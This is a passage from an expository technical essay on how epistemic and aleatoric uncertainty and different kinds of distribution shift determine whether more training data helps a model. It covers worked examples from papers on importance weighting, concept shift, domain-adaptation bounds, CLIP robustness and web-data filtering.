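Williams has a practical reason to welcome this flexibility. Estimating epistemic uncertainty often requires running many versions of a model on each image, while estimating aleatoric uncertainty can take just one run. Designers who treat unknown objects as a property of the data can use out-of-distribution examples to train a single network to recognise them.

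It is still odd to call the uncertainty about a snowplough aleatoric, because a snowplough in plain view isn't ambiguous and chance plays no part in the error. But Williams's argument shows that such an error may be impossible to remove with data. One might reply that only the list of labels is at fault, and that premise 3, that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, holds once the list is complete.

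### More rows or more columns

"More data" can mean more observations or more features, and the two affect uncertainty differently. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026), a paper on adjusting the uncertainty estimates of ensembles, distinguishes them by treating a dataset as a table with a row for each training observation and a column for each feature. Adding rows reduces epistemic uncertainty and leaves aleatoric uncertainty unchanged. Adding columns reduces aleatoric uncertainty on average and typically increases epistemic uncertainty.

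Adding columns can also raise the aleatoric uncertainty in a single case. Heiss and colleagues imagine a model that predicts whether a home will sell, given its price and size. A small apartment listed at 10 million dollars has almost no chance of selling, so there is little uncertainty about the outcome. Adding a column that identifies the apartment as a penthouse on Park Avenue may raise the chance to about one half, which increases the aleatoric uncertainty.

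Whether new data adds a row or a column depends on what counts as an observation, which is not always clear. Suppose a hospital measures each patient repeatedly. If each patient is one observation, an extra measurement adds a column, and any uncertainty it removes was aleatoric. If each measurement is one observation, it adds a row, and the uncertainty it removes was epistemic. Heiss and colleagues therefore recommend agreeing on what an observation is before discussing the two kinds of uncertainty.

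"More rows" is incomplete as well, because the rows have to come from somewhere. Heiss and colleagues note that extra observations in one region of the inputs mainly reduce epistemic uncertainty in that region. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, build this dependence into a definition. For them, the reducible part of an uncertainty is the drop one should expect from unlimited further data gathered under a stated policy π:

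reducible part under π = h(pₙ) − E[h(p∞)]

Here pₙ is the model's prediction after n training examples, p∞ is its prediction after infinitely many more, and h is a measure of a prediction's uncertainty, such as entropy. E is the average over the examples that the policy might produce. For the same car, snowy image and current prediction, the reducible part may be large if the policy is to film in Boston in January and zero if the policy is to film in San Francisco.

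Bickford Smith and colleagues note that the choice of policy can stop mattering if three strict conditions hold. The true relation must be among the candidate models, the learner must update its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, and the policy must sample densely across the whole input space. A policy of filming only in San Francisco fails the last condition.

### Young's two regions

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which the list of labels is complete and only the source of the data matters. The input X and the label are each 0 or 1. One toss of a fair coin permanently sets a hidden bit J. At X = 0, every label is a fresh coin toss, independent of J. At X = 1, the label always equals J. All the training examples have X = 0, and the task is to predict the label at X = 1. For instance, X = 0 could be San Francisco, X = 1 Boston, and J a local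 rule in Boston that leaves no trace in San Francisco.

Any particular sequence of n training labels has a probability of (½)ⁿ if J is 0 and the same probability if J is 1. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(J = 1 | D) = ½ · (½)ⁿ / [½ · (½)ⁿ + ½ · (½)ⁿ] = ½

The training data leave the probability of J = 1 at one half, however large n is. The prediction at X = 1 is therefore 50–50, and the total uncertainty is log 2 (1 bit, or 0.693 nats in the natural logarithms that Young uses). Anyone who knew J would know the label for certain, so the expected entropy, the aleatoric part, is zero. The mutual information is the total uncertainty minus the expected entropy, so it is log 2 for every n.

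Now suppose we observe one label at X = 1. That label equals J, so the posterior probability that J = 1 becomes 0 or 1, and the mutual information falls to zero.

To describe such cases, Young defines an acquisition class as a set of plans for collecting further data, which always includes the plan of collecting nothing. For a class A, EU(A) is the lowest value to which a plan in A can reduce the mutual information on average, with no limit on budget. Adding plans to a class never raises EU(A). In the example, EU(A) is log 2 if A allows only further draws from the training distribution, but zero if A also allows a single draw at X = 1. Whether an uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on the acquisition class as well as on the uncertainty itself.

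### A measure and a definition that conflict

Young uses the example to compare two common commitments about epistemic uncertainty:

- (M) Epistemic uncertainty is the mutual-information term.
- (D) Epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data.

M and D can't both hold in every case if all uncertainty is either aleatoric or epistemic. Under M, all of the log 2 is epistemic, so the aleatoric part is zero. Under D, none of it is epistemic, because no amount of training data reduces it, so the aleatoric part is log 2.

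Under D, an uncertainty can count as aleatoric even though one observation would remove it, and under M, epistemic uncertainty need not shrink as training data accumulate. M matches the sense of "epistemic" as "due to ignorance", which makes premise 2 true, while D makes premise 3 true. The case for collecting more data is weak because, as the example shows, no single meaning of "epistemic" can guarantee both premises if the data all come from the training distribution.

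Bickford Smith and colleagues had already distinguished the mutual information from the long-run reduction in uncertainty and given a condition that connects them. If further data would eventually single out one candidate model, the mutual information is the reduction the learner should expect, given its present beliefs. Even then, they call it only an estimate, which can be far off when the learner has seen little data. In the two-region example, data from X = 0 never single out a value of J, so the condition fails completely.

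Young replaces the two kinds of uncertainty with three. Aleatoric uncertainty is still what remains for someone who knows J. The mutual information after n examples, EU(n), then splits according to what can remove it:

sample-reducible part = EU(n) − EU(training draws only)

mechanism-reducible part = EU(training draws only) − EU(a wider class)

More data from the training distribution removes the sample-reducible part of the uncertainty, but removing the mechanism-reducible part requires data collected in a different way. In the two-region example, the whole log 2 is mechanism-reducible. For a real car, uncertainty about a kind of junction that appears only rarely in the training data would be mostly sample-reducible. Uncertainty about snow could be mostly mechanism-reducible if no training image contained any.

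These parts add up to the total only if the wider class can remove all the ignorance, and some classes can't. Hüllermeier and Waegeman imagine someone estimating a coin's bias from a long run of tosses when another coin might replace it at any moment. The tosses so far may give no information about the next coin, and nobody can toss that coin before it arrives. Under Young's definitions, ignorance of the next coin's bias would be epistemic but neither sample-reducible nor mechanism-reducible relative to the data available today.

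Young concludes that a single number for epistemic uncertainty combines two recommendations, to collect more data and to collect different data. An engineer cannot tell from a value of log 2 which one to follow.

Recalibration doesn't help either, according to Young, although the physicists Haußmann and colleagues list it among the remedies for shift. Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies. Averaged over both possible values of J, the label at X = 1 is 1 half the time, so a 50–50 prediction is already calibrated and leaves nothing to adjust. In any actual deployment, though, J has only one value, so a series of labels at X = 1 would soon show that the 50–50 prediction is poor. But those labels would be the kind of data that was missing, and the first one would already be enough to identify J.

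### Noisy labels and rare examples

Young also considers a version with noise, in which the label at X = 1 differs from J with probability ε. If ε is 0.1, one candidate model gives a label 90% probability and the other gives it 10%, like the opposed pair in the earlier worked decomposition. The mutual information is therefore the same 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats, and collecting more examples at X = 0 doesn't change it.

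Labels collected at X = 1, which Young calls probes, do reduce it. The rate depends on how far the two models' predictions overlap, which the Bhattacharyya coefficient measures. For each label, one multiplies the two models' probabilities and takes the square root, then adds the results:

√(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6

A coefficient of 1 means the models make identical predictions, and 0 means no label is possible under both. For k independent probes the coefficient is 0.6ᵏ, and Young proves that the remaining mutual information is at most 0.6ᵏ nats. The proof starts from the fact that mutual information cannot exceed the remaining uncertainty about J. If J = 1 has posterior probability p, that uncertainty is at most 2√(p(1 − p)), and this bound averages exactly 0.6ᵏ over all possible probe results.

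After ten probes the bound is about 0.006 nats. The bound is loose for small k, and the exact average falls faster at first, from 0.368 nats to 0.146 after one probe and 0.083 after two. At X = 0 both models predict 50–50, so the coefficient is √(0.5 × 0.5) + √(0.5 × 0.5) = 1. Since 1ⁿ is always 1, collecting more data from X = 0 does not help. Young calls these rates the exchange rates of the two sources of data.

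A training distribution that never includes a certain kind of input is an extreme case. Young therefore lets a fraction η of the training examples fall at X = 1. With ε at 0.1, the mutual information after n training examples lies between two bounds:

0.184 × (1 − 0.64η)ⁿ ≤ EU(n) ≤ (1 − 0.4η)ⁿ

If η is above zero, both bounds shrink toward zero as n grows, so D is literally true and no longer contradicts M. But the amount of data required grows in proportion to 1/η. The lower bound implies that at least 0.092 nats, a quarter of the original amount, remain until n exceeds about 0.78/η.

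Suppose one training example in a million falls at X = 1. At least 0.092 nats of epistemic uncertainty then remain until the training set has about 780,000 examples, when the exact figure is about 0.23. The upper bound guarantees less than 0.01 nats only after about 11.5 million training examples, but ten probes at X = 1 give the same guarantee. More European data would eventually include the rare European traffic sign but not the Chinese one from the discussion of support, so the two signs differ in principle. For a team with a fixed budget, they may pose much the same problem.

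The same slow decline makes it hard to tell the two kinds of epistemic uncertainty apart by checking whether uncertainty falls as data are added. Young proves that if the training data carry no information about J, adding more cannot lower the mutual information and may raise it. A statistically significant fall is therefore evidence that the training data are informative. Young built a test on this and ran it ten times on each of two artificial problems. It detected a fall in all ten runs on the problem with informative data and in none of the ten on the other. A flat curve is inconclusive, since the uncertainty may be falling too slowly to notice. The test also requires exact values of the mutual information, which are available only when all the candidate models are known, and Young argues that the disagreement of an ensemble is no substitute.

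### Reducible in principle

Many researchers would say that they never believed D. By "reducible" they meant reducible in principle by some data, and a label at X = 1 counts. The literature partly supports them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that additional information can reduce epistemic uncertainty "in principle". The ICLR Blogposts essay, describing the usual view, gives the example of a model that could train on more data from new regions of the inputs. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen don't restrict the source of the data.

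Young anticipates this objection and answers that the objection abandons D as stated, because anyone who says "some data" must then say which data are available. If every conceivable observation is available, D becomes equivalent to M, and calling an uncertainty "reducible" adds nothing to calling it ignorance.

Young also argues that people rely on the narrower reading in their methods, even if they don't hold it themselves. Active-learning systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by sampling more data. Researchers validate an estimator by showing that its epistemic estimates fall as the training set grows, as Kendall and Gal did in an influential 2017 paper. According to Young, this decline is built into the formula of the estimator that Amini and colleagues published in 2020.

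The objection has some force as a point about what researchers meant. Young quotes Kendall and Gal's description of epistemic uncertainty as something one can explain away "given enough data", which doesn't specify where the data come from. But Young's narrower reading has precedent in Hüllermeier and Waegeman, who hold the training distribution P fixed when they explain how more data reduce uncertainty. They write that with unlimited data a consistent learner will identify the best hypothesis, meaning the one with the lowest risk under P. In the two-region example, P gives no weight to X = 1, so a hypothesis that is right there and one that is wrong there have the same risk. A learner could therefore meet this standard and still have no information about the label it has to predict.

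Young's reply about practice is weakest for active learning. An active learner usually requests the label of the input it is uncertain about. If its pool of unlabelled examples contained even one with X = 1, it could request that label and settle J immediately. Lahoti and colleagues' experiment on heart patients probably worked this way, with a pool that already included the foreign patients. Young's criticism applies to systems whose pool lacks the unfamiliar inputs, and to teams that respond to a warning by collecting more of the kind of data they already have.

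The reply is stronger when applied to how estimates of epistemic uncertainty are validated. When researchers add training data from the same distribution and check that the estimate falls, they test only the part of the uncertainty that more samples from that distribution can reduce. Even Heiss and colleagues, who are careful about the phrase "more data", support their account partly by showing that estimated epistemic uncertainty falls as training sets for text classification grow. That result is good evidence only about new texts of the same kind.

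The two-region example proves that mechanism-reducible uncertainty can exist, but not that it is common. It relies on the strong assumption that J has no effect on the training data. Real regions usually have something in common. Cyclists have much the same shape in Boston as in San Francisco, and learning that shape on dry roads provides part of what is needed for snow.

Heiss and colleagues describe a case at the opposite extreme. An engineer has data on an electronic component at temperatures from 10 to 120 °C, and every component above 100 °C has failed. A temperature of 500 °C is far outside the data, but the engineer can be fairly certain that a component would fail there too. Background knowledge rules out models in which components work again at higher temperatures, so little epistemic uncertainty is left for new data to remove. Most shifts probably fall between this case and Young's,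 and the mathematics alone does not determine where a particular shift falls.

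## What added data does under each kind of shift

Engineers facing a shift can collect more examples from the old setting, unlabelled inputs from the new setting, labelled examples from the new setting, or extra features for each example. Which of these helps depends on the kind of shift.

| Shift | More old examples | Unlabelled new inputs | Labelled new examples | New features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
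| Covariate shift within the old support | Help, at a discount | Supply weights for the old examples | Help | Rarely necessary |
| Covariate shift outside the old support | Help only if the model extrapolates well | Show that the inputs are unfamiliar | Help | Help if they look alike in both settings |
| Label shift | Help | Supply the new class frequencies | Help, but often unnecessary | Rarely necessary |
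| Concept shift | Can mislead | Little use alone | Usually necessary | Can make the old examples valid again |
| Unseen class | Do not help | May contain the new class | Necessary, with a new label | Do not help alone |

Some shifts are better remedied by a repair than by more data. A car's camera images may turn dim because winter has come or because its software is mishandling the brightness setting. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a change in the population and a fault in the data pipeline can produce the same shift in a model's inputs. Their method reproduces both kinds of change on older data with known labels to estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would improve it. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates.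 If the cause is a fault, engineers should repair it, since retraining on the dim images would only adapt the model to the fault.

### The price of reweighting old data

In the earlier example of the rainier city, importance weights of 8 for wet images and about 0.63 for dry ones gave the correct risk without any labels from the new city. The weighted estimate is right on average, but it is noisier than an unweighted one because it depends heavily on a few wet images.

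Statisticians measure this loss by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally reliable average:

effective size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Importance weights average 1, so for a large sample this is roughly n divided by the average squared weight. In the rainier city the average squared weight is 0.05 × 8² + 0.95 × 0.63² ≈ 3.58, so 10,000 San Francisco images are worth about 2,800 from the new city. The formula is a rule of thumb because it ignores which images the classifier gets wrong. This classifier errs most on wet images, which also have the largest weights, so for estimating its error rate the 10,000 images are worth only about 1,500 from the new city.

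The loss grows very quickly with the size of the shift. Suppose each input is a single number, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in training, N(0, 1), and the same curve with mean m in deployment, N(m, 1). The weight is the ratio of the two densities:

w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2)

The average of w² over the training distribution is exp(m²), so n training examples have an effective size of about n / exp(m²).

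| Shift m | Average squared weight | Effective size of a million examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 368,000 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 18,300 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 123 |
| 4 | 8.9 million | 0.1 |

At m = 3, half of the deployment inputs are above 3, but only 1,350 of the million training inputs are expected to be. About 4% of the deployment inputs are above 4.75, where only one training input is expected. Engineers could match the whole million by labelling about 123 inputs from the new setting, and a second million old examples would be worth only another 123. The two distributions have the same support for every m, which guarantees that enough old data can eventually correct for the shift, but the amount needed may be more than anyone could collect.

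Weights also matter less for training a model than for estimating its error. If the true relation is among the candidate models, covariate shift within the support doesn't change which model is best, and training on enough old data will find it with or without weights. If every candidate is too simple, as when fitting a straight line to a curve, the weights determine which part of the curve the line fits well.

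### Correcting class frequencies

Label shift is usually the easiest kind to correct. The old data already show what each class looks like, so engineers need only the new class frequencies. They multiply each output probability by the ratio of the class's new frequency to its old one, then rescale the results to add up to one.

They can often estimate the new frequencies without labels. Suppose tests in San Francisco showed that the classifier labels 90% of cyclists and 10% of pedestrians as cyclists. If a fraction q of the people in the new city are cyclists, the classifier should label a fraction 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) of the people there as cyclists. If it labels 36.7% of them as cyclists, q is about one third.

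This calculation relies on cyclists looking the same in both cities. If the new city's cyclists wear rain capes and the classifier recognises only 60% of them, the calculation still produces a wrong answer. A few hundred labelled images would expose the problem.

### Inputs outside the old support

Reweighting cannot help with snow if the old data contain none. Suppose two classifiers label every San Francisco image correctly. One recognises cyclists by the shape of a rider and two wheels, and the other by the painted lane beneath them. In Boston, snow covers the paint and the second classifier fails. Collecting more images from San Francisco would not reveal which classifier is better, because both label all of them correctly.

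Mucsányi and colleagues call the shape a robust cue and the paint a spurious one. Their example is a classifier that recognises cars by the highway in the background. They note that ordinary training doesn't stop a model from relying on spurious cues alone, and that such a model can do very well on test images from the training distribution.

The choice between the two classifiers therefore depends on inductive bias, the preferences built into a model's design and training procedure. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as underspecification, in which many different models fit the training data and inductive biases guide training toward one of them. Good built-in assumptions can make old data useful far outside their support, as with the electronic component that an engineer expects to fail at 500 °C, while poor assumptions can make the same data useless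 there.

More data from the old city can still help if the spurious cue sometimes fails there too. A few images of cyclists on unpainted roads would be evidence against the second classifier. Such images might be rare, but they would be within the support of the training distribution, so collecting more data would eventually yield enough of them to matter.

### When the relation itself changes

Concept shift can happen without changing the distribution of the inputs. *Explanation Shift* (2022) gives an example with two independent inputs that have the same bell-curve distribution. With illustrative numbers, the label was 3x₁ + x₂ plus noise before the shift and is x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise after it. The inputs and the labels each keep the same distribution, so looking at either one alone would show no change.

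A model trained on the old data is nevertheless badly wrong. If each input has a variance of 1, the model's average squared error is (3 − 1)² × 2 = 8 higher than that of the correct new model. Even unlimited old data would not reduce this gap. Suppose engineers instead fit one model to plenty of data from both periods. If a fraction s of the data is old, the extra error is 8s², which is 2 when half the data is old and about 6.5 when nine tenths is. Adding old examples makes the model worse, because each one is evidence for a relation that no longer holds.

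A changed relation often means that the model lacks a variable. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* makes this precise for a numerical label Y, an observed input x and an omitted variable Z:

Var(Y | x) = E[Var(Y | x, Z)] + E[(E(Y | x, Z) − E(Y | x))²]

Both outer averages run over the values Z takes when the input is x. The first term is the variance that would remain on average if the model also had Z. The second is the average squared error from predicting without Z.

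Suppose a car predicts its stopping distance from a camera image of a road that looks wet. The average distance is 30 metres on water and 50 on invisible ice, with a standard deviation of 5 in each case. In a mild city, 10% of such roads are icy:

- The best prediction is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 50 = 32 metres.
- The first term is 5² = 25.
- The second term is 0.9 × 2² + 0.1 × 18² = 36, so the total variance is 61.

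In a colder city, half of the roads that look the same are icy. The best prediction is now 40 metres, the second term is 100 and the total variance is 125. For a model that has only the camera, this is concept shift, because the best prediction for the same image has changed. More examples from the mild city would only reinforce the prediction of 32 metres.

If engineers add a sensor that detects ice, the best predictions are 30 and 50 metres in both cities, with a variance of 25, and the concept shift disappears. Examples from the mild city then become useful in the cold one if they include the sensor's readings. Engineers who never recorded those readings may have to collect the old data again.

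*Sources of Uncertainty* extends this to a general recipe of adding variables until the relation is the same in every setting, but concedes that the recipe has "little practical value", since people rarely know all the variables and may not be able to measure them. In one of its examples, experts read survey answers and assign each job to an occupational category. Experts from different institutes chose the same category 57% of the time, compared with about 71% and 84% for pairs from the same institute. Part of the difference comes from each institute's unwritten rules, so a model trained on one institute's labels would not transfer well to another.

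Written background about the place the data comes from can partly account for variables missing from a table. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) notes that under concept shift in tabular data, the old data "may provide little insight" into the new setting. Its method uses a language model to turn each row into a list of numbers, and can include this background. The evaluation covers 7,650 real shifts from one place to another, in three datasets.

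New features do not always help, even when they contain the right information. Oh and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in prostate tissue, using either ordinary photographs of stained tissue, which had three channels, or infrared images of the same sections, which had ten. On new patients, the networks trained on infrared images had an accuracy of 76.4% and an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 83.9% and 0.91 for those trained on photographs.

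The researchers then used another network to convert the infrared images into artificial photographs of stained tissue, and networks trained on those photographs reached 83.2%. The infrared images must therefore have contained nearly everything the task required, but the networks trained on them directly had made little use of the tissue's structure. When the researchers reduced each infrared image to a single average spectrum and retrained, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. Doing the same with the ordinary photographs lowered accuracy by more than 20 points.

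Faulty labels cause a similar problem. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, but annotators mislabel a random 10% of cases. The disease rate in the training data will be 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%. *Sources of Uncertainty* points out that a larger sample does not reduce this kind of bias. A model trained on unlimited data from the same annotators would still estimate the rate at 14%.

### A bound on error in the new setting

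*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that the usual guarantee about a classifier's error on new examples fails across distributions, because the inequality behind it (Hoeffding's) does not hold there. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a replacement. For any classifier h in a chosen class H, with S for the old (source) distribution and T for the new (target) one:

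error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

The first term on the right is the classifier's error in the old setting. The second, ½d, is the largest difference that any pair of classifiers from H can show between how often they disagree on the old inputs and how often they disagree on the new ones. The third, λ, is the lowest combined error, old plus new, that a single classifier in H can achieve.

Suppose the car's classifier errs on 2% of San Francisco images. Suppose also that the pair of classifiers most affected by the move disagrees on 1% of images in San Francisco and 31% in Boston, and the best single classifier errs on 1% in San Francisco and 2% in Boston. The bound on the error of the car's classifier in Boston is then 2% + (31% − 1%) + (1% + 2%) = 35%.

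The proof compares h with the best single classifier, h\*. In Boston, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h\* or where h\* is wrong. The two disagree in Boston at most ½d more often than in San Francisco, where their rate of disagreement is no more than the sum of their error rates. Combining these limits gives the bound.

Each term depends on a different kind of data. Labelled old examples help engineers find a classifier with a low first term. Unlabelled inputs from both settings let them estimate the second term, for instance by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, but do not reduce it. In practice, estimating λ requires labels from the new setting. Ben-David and colleagues observe that anyone with enough of those labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt an old classifier.

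When regulators reclassify scooter riders, the images stay the same, so ½d is zero and the shift affects only λ. In Young's two-region example, two classifiers can agree on every input at X = 0 and disagree on every input at X = 1, so ½d is 1, its maximum. More data from the training distribution changes neither ½d nor λ.

The bound is often well above the actual error. Ben-David and colleagues tested their ideas on classifiers that labeled Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with clothing reviews as the new setting and reviews of other products as the old one. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was above one half, so the bound did not guarantee better accuracy than random guessing. Still, errors were higher for products more distant from clothing.

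They also asked how to combine a few labelled examples from the new setting with many from the old one. Their learner minimises a weighted sum of the two error rates, with weight α on the new examples, which make up a fraction β of the total. The uncertainty of that sum depends on the factor

α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β)

This is the average squared weight again. With β = 0.05 and α = 0.40, it equals 3.58, as it did for the rainier city. Its minimum is 1, when every example has equal weight. Giving the new examples extra weight therefore makes the estimate noisier, though it reduces the bias from the old setting.

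According to the theory, the best weight on the old examples falls to zero once there are about V/A² labelled new ones. Here V measures how flexible the class of classifiers is, and A is the total difference between the settings (½d + λ, plus an allowance for sampling error). With V = 1,601 and A = 0.715, values close to those of the Amazon reviews, the threshold is about 3,130 new examples. Beyond it, adding even an unlimited supply of old reviews would make the bound worse. The figure of 3,130 is only a rough guide because it comes from a loose bound. A threshold exists because enough new data can bring the error below a floor set by the difference between the settings, which old data can never do.

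*CTRL Your Shift* (2025) derives a similar trade-off for organisations with many small datasets, assuming the differences between datasets are random. Pooling two datasets reduces the error from small samples but adds error from the shift, and this added error grows with the shifted dataset's share of the pool.

### A little shifted data and a lot

The theory suggests that shifted data might help in small amounts and hurt in large ones. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, showed that this can happen. In their simplest example, the two classes are bell curves with means −μ and μ and a variance of 1, and both means are higher by Δ in the shifted data. A classifier places its threshold halfway between the averages of the two classes. With n examples from the setting of interest and m shifted ones, pooled as if they were the same, its expected error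 in the setting of interest is

½ [Φ((mΔ − Nμ) / √(N(N+1))) + Φ((−mΔ − Nμ) / √(N(N+1)))]

where N = n + m and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

When μ = 1, Δ = 0.6 and n = 4, the expected error is 18.6% with no shifted examples. Adding two lowers it to 18.1%, but as the number added grows without limit, the error rises to 20.0%. With so few examples, the threshold varies widely from sample to sample, and the first additions reduce that variation. Later additions move the threshold toward the wrong value.

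De Silva and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained a network to tell birds from cats and added rotated pictures of both animals to its training data. Adding slightly rotated pictures reduced the error on upright ones, and adding more reduced it further. When the rotation was 60 or 135 degrees, the error was higher with 20 rotated pictures per upright one than with fewer. Blurred pictures had similar effects on a network that told frogs from horses, and so did sketches on a network that classified photographs of dogs, elephants and horses.

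As the researchers added pictures of ships and trucks to 100 pictures of birds and cats, the error rose even when they randomly cropped and flipped the pictures, tuned the training settings, or began with a network already trained on other pictures. But when they marked which examples were shifted and chose suitable weights, more shifted data lowered the error throughout. Engineers who merge datasets should therefore at least record where each example came from.

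The added data did not always do harm. Adding ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes to a CIFAR-10 training set kept lowering the error on CIFAR-10, though more slowly than adding more CIFAR-10 pictures did. Where harm did occur, it shrank or vanished as the number of examples from the setting of interest grew. Many of the experiments used very few such examples, sometimes only ten per class, so the results apply best to teams with little data from the setting they care about.

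### Adding a second hospital

De Silva and colleagues added data unlike the test data. Data from the test setting can also do harm, which is more surprising. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect disease in chest X-rays from one hospital dataset, then trained others on that dataset plus a second. They tested both sets of networks on patients from the two datasets. Four datasets and nine diagnostic labels gave 108 combinations to compare.

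The researchers divided the test patients into four groups, those with and without the disease at each hospital, and recorded accuracy for the worst-performing group. Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 cases, or about 43%. When they discarded some images to keep the training set the same size, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of cases.

The researchers attribute this to a shortcut. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one hospital's dataset and 1.3% in the other's. Within either dataset, recognising the hospital doesn't help predict who is ill. In the combined data, an image from the first hospital is about five times as likely to show pneumonia, and networks can easily recognise a hospital from traces left by its equipment and procedures. A network that uses this shortcut will do better on ill patients at the first hospital and healthy ones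 at the second, and worse on the other two groups. Accuracy changed in this way in 37 of the 47 cases.

If the two hospitals keep the same disease rates, using the hospital as a clue is a correct use of class frequencies and can raise average accuracy. However, it causes more missed diagnoses among ill patients at the hospital where the disease is rare. Worst-group accuracy, a severe measure, captures these errors. For pneumonia, its median was only 0.16, so the networks misdiagnosed most of the worst-served group. Lowering the threshold for a positive diagnosis might have prevented some of these errors.

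Extra data almost always helped models detect an enlarged heart but seldom helped them detect pneumonia, which is harder to see. Discarding images until both hospitals had the same disease rate often helped, but sometimes lowered worst-group accuracy. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) similarly reports that adding sources of health data sometimes lowered overall accuracy and accuracy for the worst-off subgroup.

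These results qualify the Risk Advisor experiment, in which adding labelled data from foreign patients probably raised accuracy on foreign patients. Compton and colleagues also added data from the population they tested on, but they measured accuracy for every group. The Risk Advisor experiment measured it only for the shifted group, so any loss of accuracy on the original patients would not have shown up.

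### Why CLIP coped with shift

The best-known success of broader data is CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web. Models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, typically lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce its test set. CLIP models lost about 6. CLIP was trained on more data than earlier models, but also on different images, with captions instead of class labels and a different training method. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of these differences in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

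They used a measure called effective robustness, which is the amount by which a model's accuracy on shifted images exceeds the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet performance. The prediction comes from a curve fitted to ordinary models, since models that do better on ImageNet usually also do better on shifted images. If ordinary models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet score 63% on the shifted images, a model with the same ImageNet accuracy that scores 69% on the shifted images has an effective robustness of 6 points.

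To test the role of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained some models on the captions and others on the class labels of the same photographs. Both groups followed about the same curve, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. The researchers then took 15 million captioned images from Flickr, on which CLIP-style training was known to produce robust models. They trained a network on the images without captions, then taught it ImageNet's classes using only captions that contained a class name.

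| Training on the Flickr images | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images first, then class names | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second method used about 11% of the captions and no language model, yet its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's. Fang and colleagues conclude that the choice of training images explains nearly all of CLIP's advantage.

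They rule out the size of the training set because earlier studies had trained models on random portions of the same data and found that accuracy changed with the amount of data but effective robustness did not. This fits the claim that data from a new source can help in ways that more data from the old source cannot. But effective robustness leaves out any gain on shifted images that is predictable from a gain on ordinary ones. More ImageNet photographs do raise accuracy on both kinds of image together, so these shifts are much milder than Young's two-region example, in which more old data has no effect.

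The experiments also don't show why the web images are better. CLIP may learn more general cues from them, or they may simply include sketches, unusual angles and cluttered backgrounds like those in the shifted tests. If the second explanation is right, CLIP succeeded because its training data had wider support, which is useful but gives less reason to expect success on kinds of input missing from that data.

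### Unfiltered text and large models

Developers of language models usually filter web text to remove spam, fragments and repetition before training on it. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether this is necessary when computing power is plentiful. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They measured how well models predicted text from three cleaner collections. Much of the unfiltered sample was therefore unlike the test data.

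A small model with 15 million parameters (adjustable numbers) did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on four of the five filtered versions, however long it was trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on all five. This extends De Silva and colleagues' findings, because the same added data can hurt a small model and help a large one.

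Even deliberate junk did little harm to large models. The researchers added new web pages with the words of each page in random order, up to eight times as much text as the original sample. At 330 million parameters, models trained on any mixture except the largest eventually made better predictions than models trained on the original sample alone. A page of shuffled words still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". Pages of random letters contain no such information, but large models trained with them came close to matching those trained on the original sample alone.

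Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can process good and bad text separately. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model that learns several tasks at once. If each task's inputs are perfectly distinguishable from those of the others and the model has enough capacity, it can learn all the tasks without interference. With too little capacity, the tasks interfere with each other and accuracy falls.

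This explanation requires the input to reveal which kind of text it is, but before the first word of a page, a model cannot tell whether the page is shuffled. Mohri and colleagues found that the models trained with shuffled pages lost their advantage on that word, and they do not expect larger models to regain it. This is a small instance of concept shift, since the same input (an empty page) has different probabilities for the next word in the two sources.

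They expect false statements to do harm for the same reason. A model trained on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn it, since the sentence looks like any other. To see how common such errors are, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and used another model to judge them. Pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one in each subject. The search was brief and does not show how often the web is wrong about more obscure or disputed matters.

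The result also requires a very large amount of computation. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat using a standard filter only at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite. With less computation, they still expect filtering to be important.

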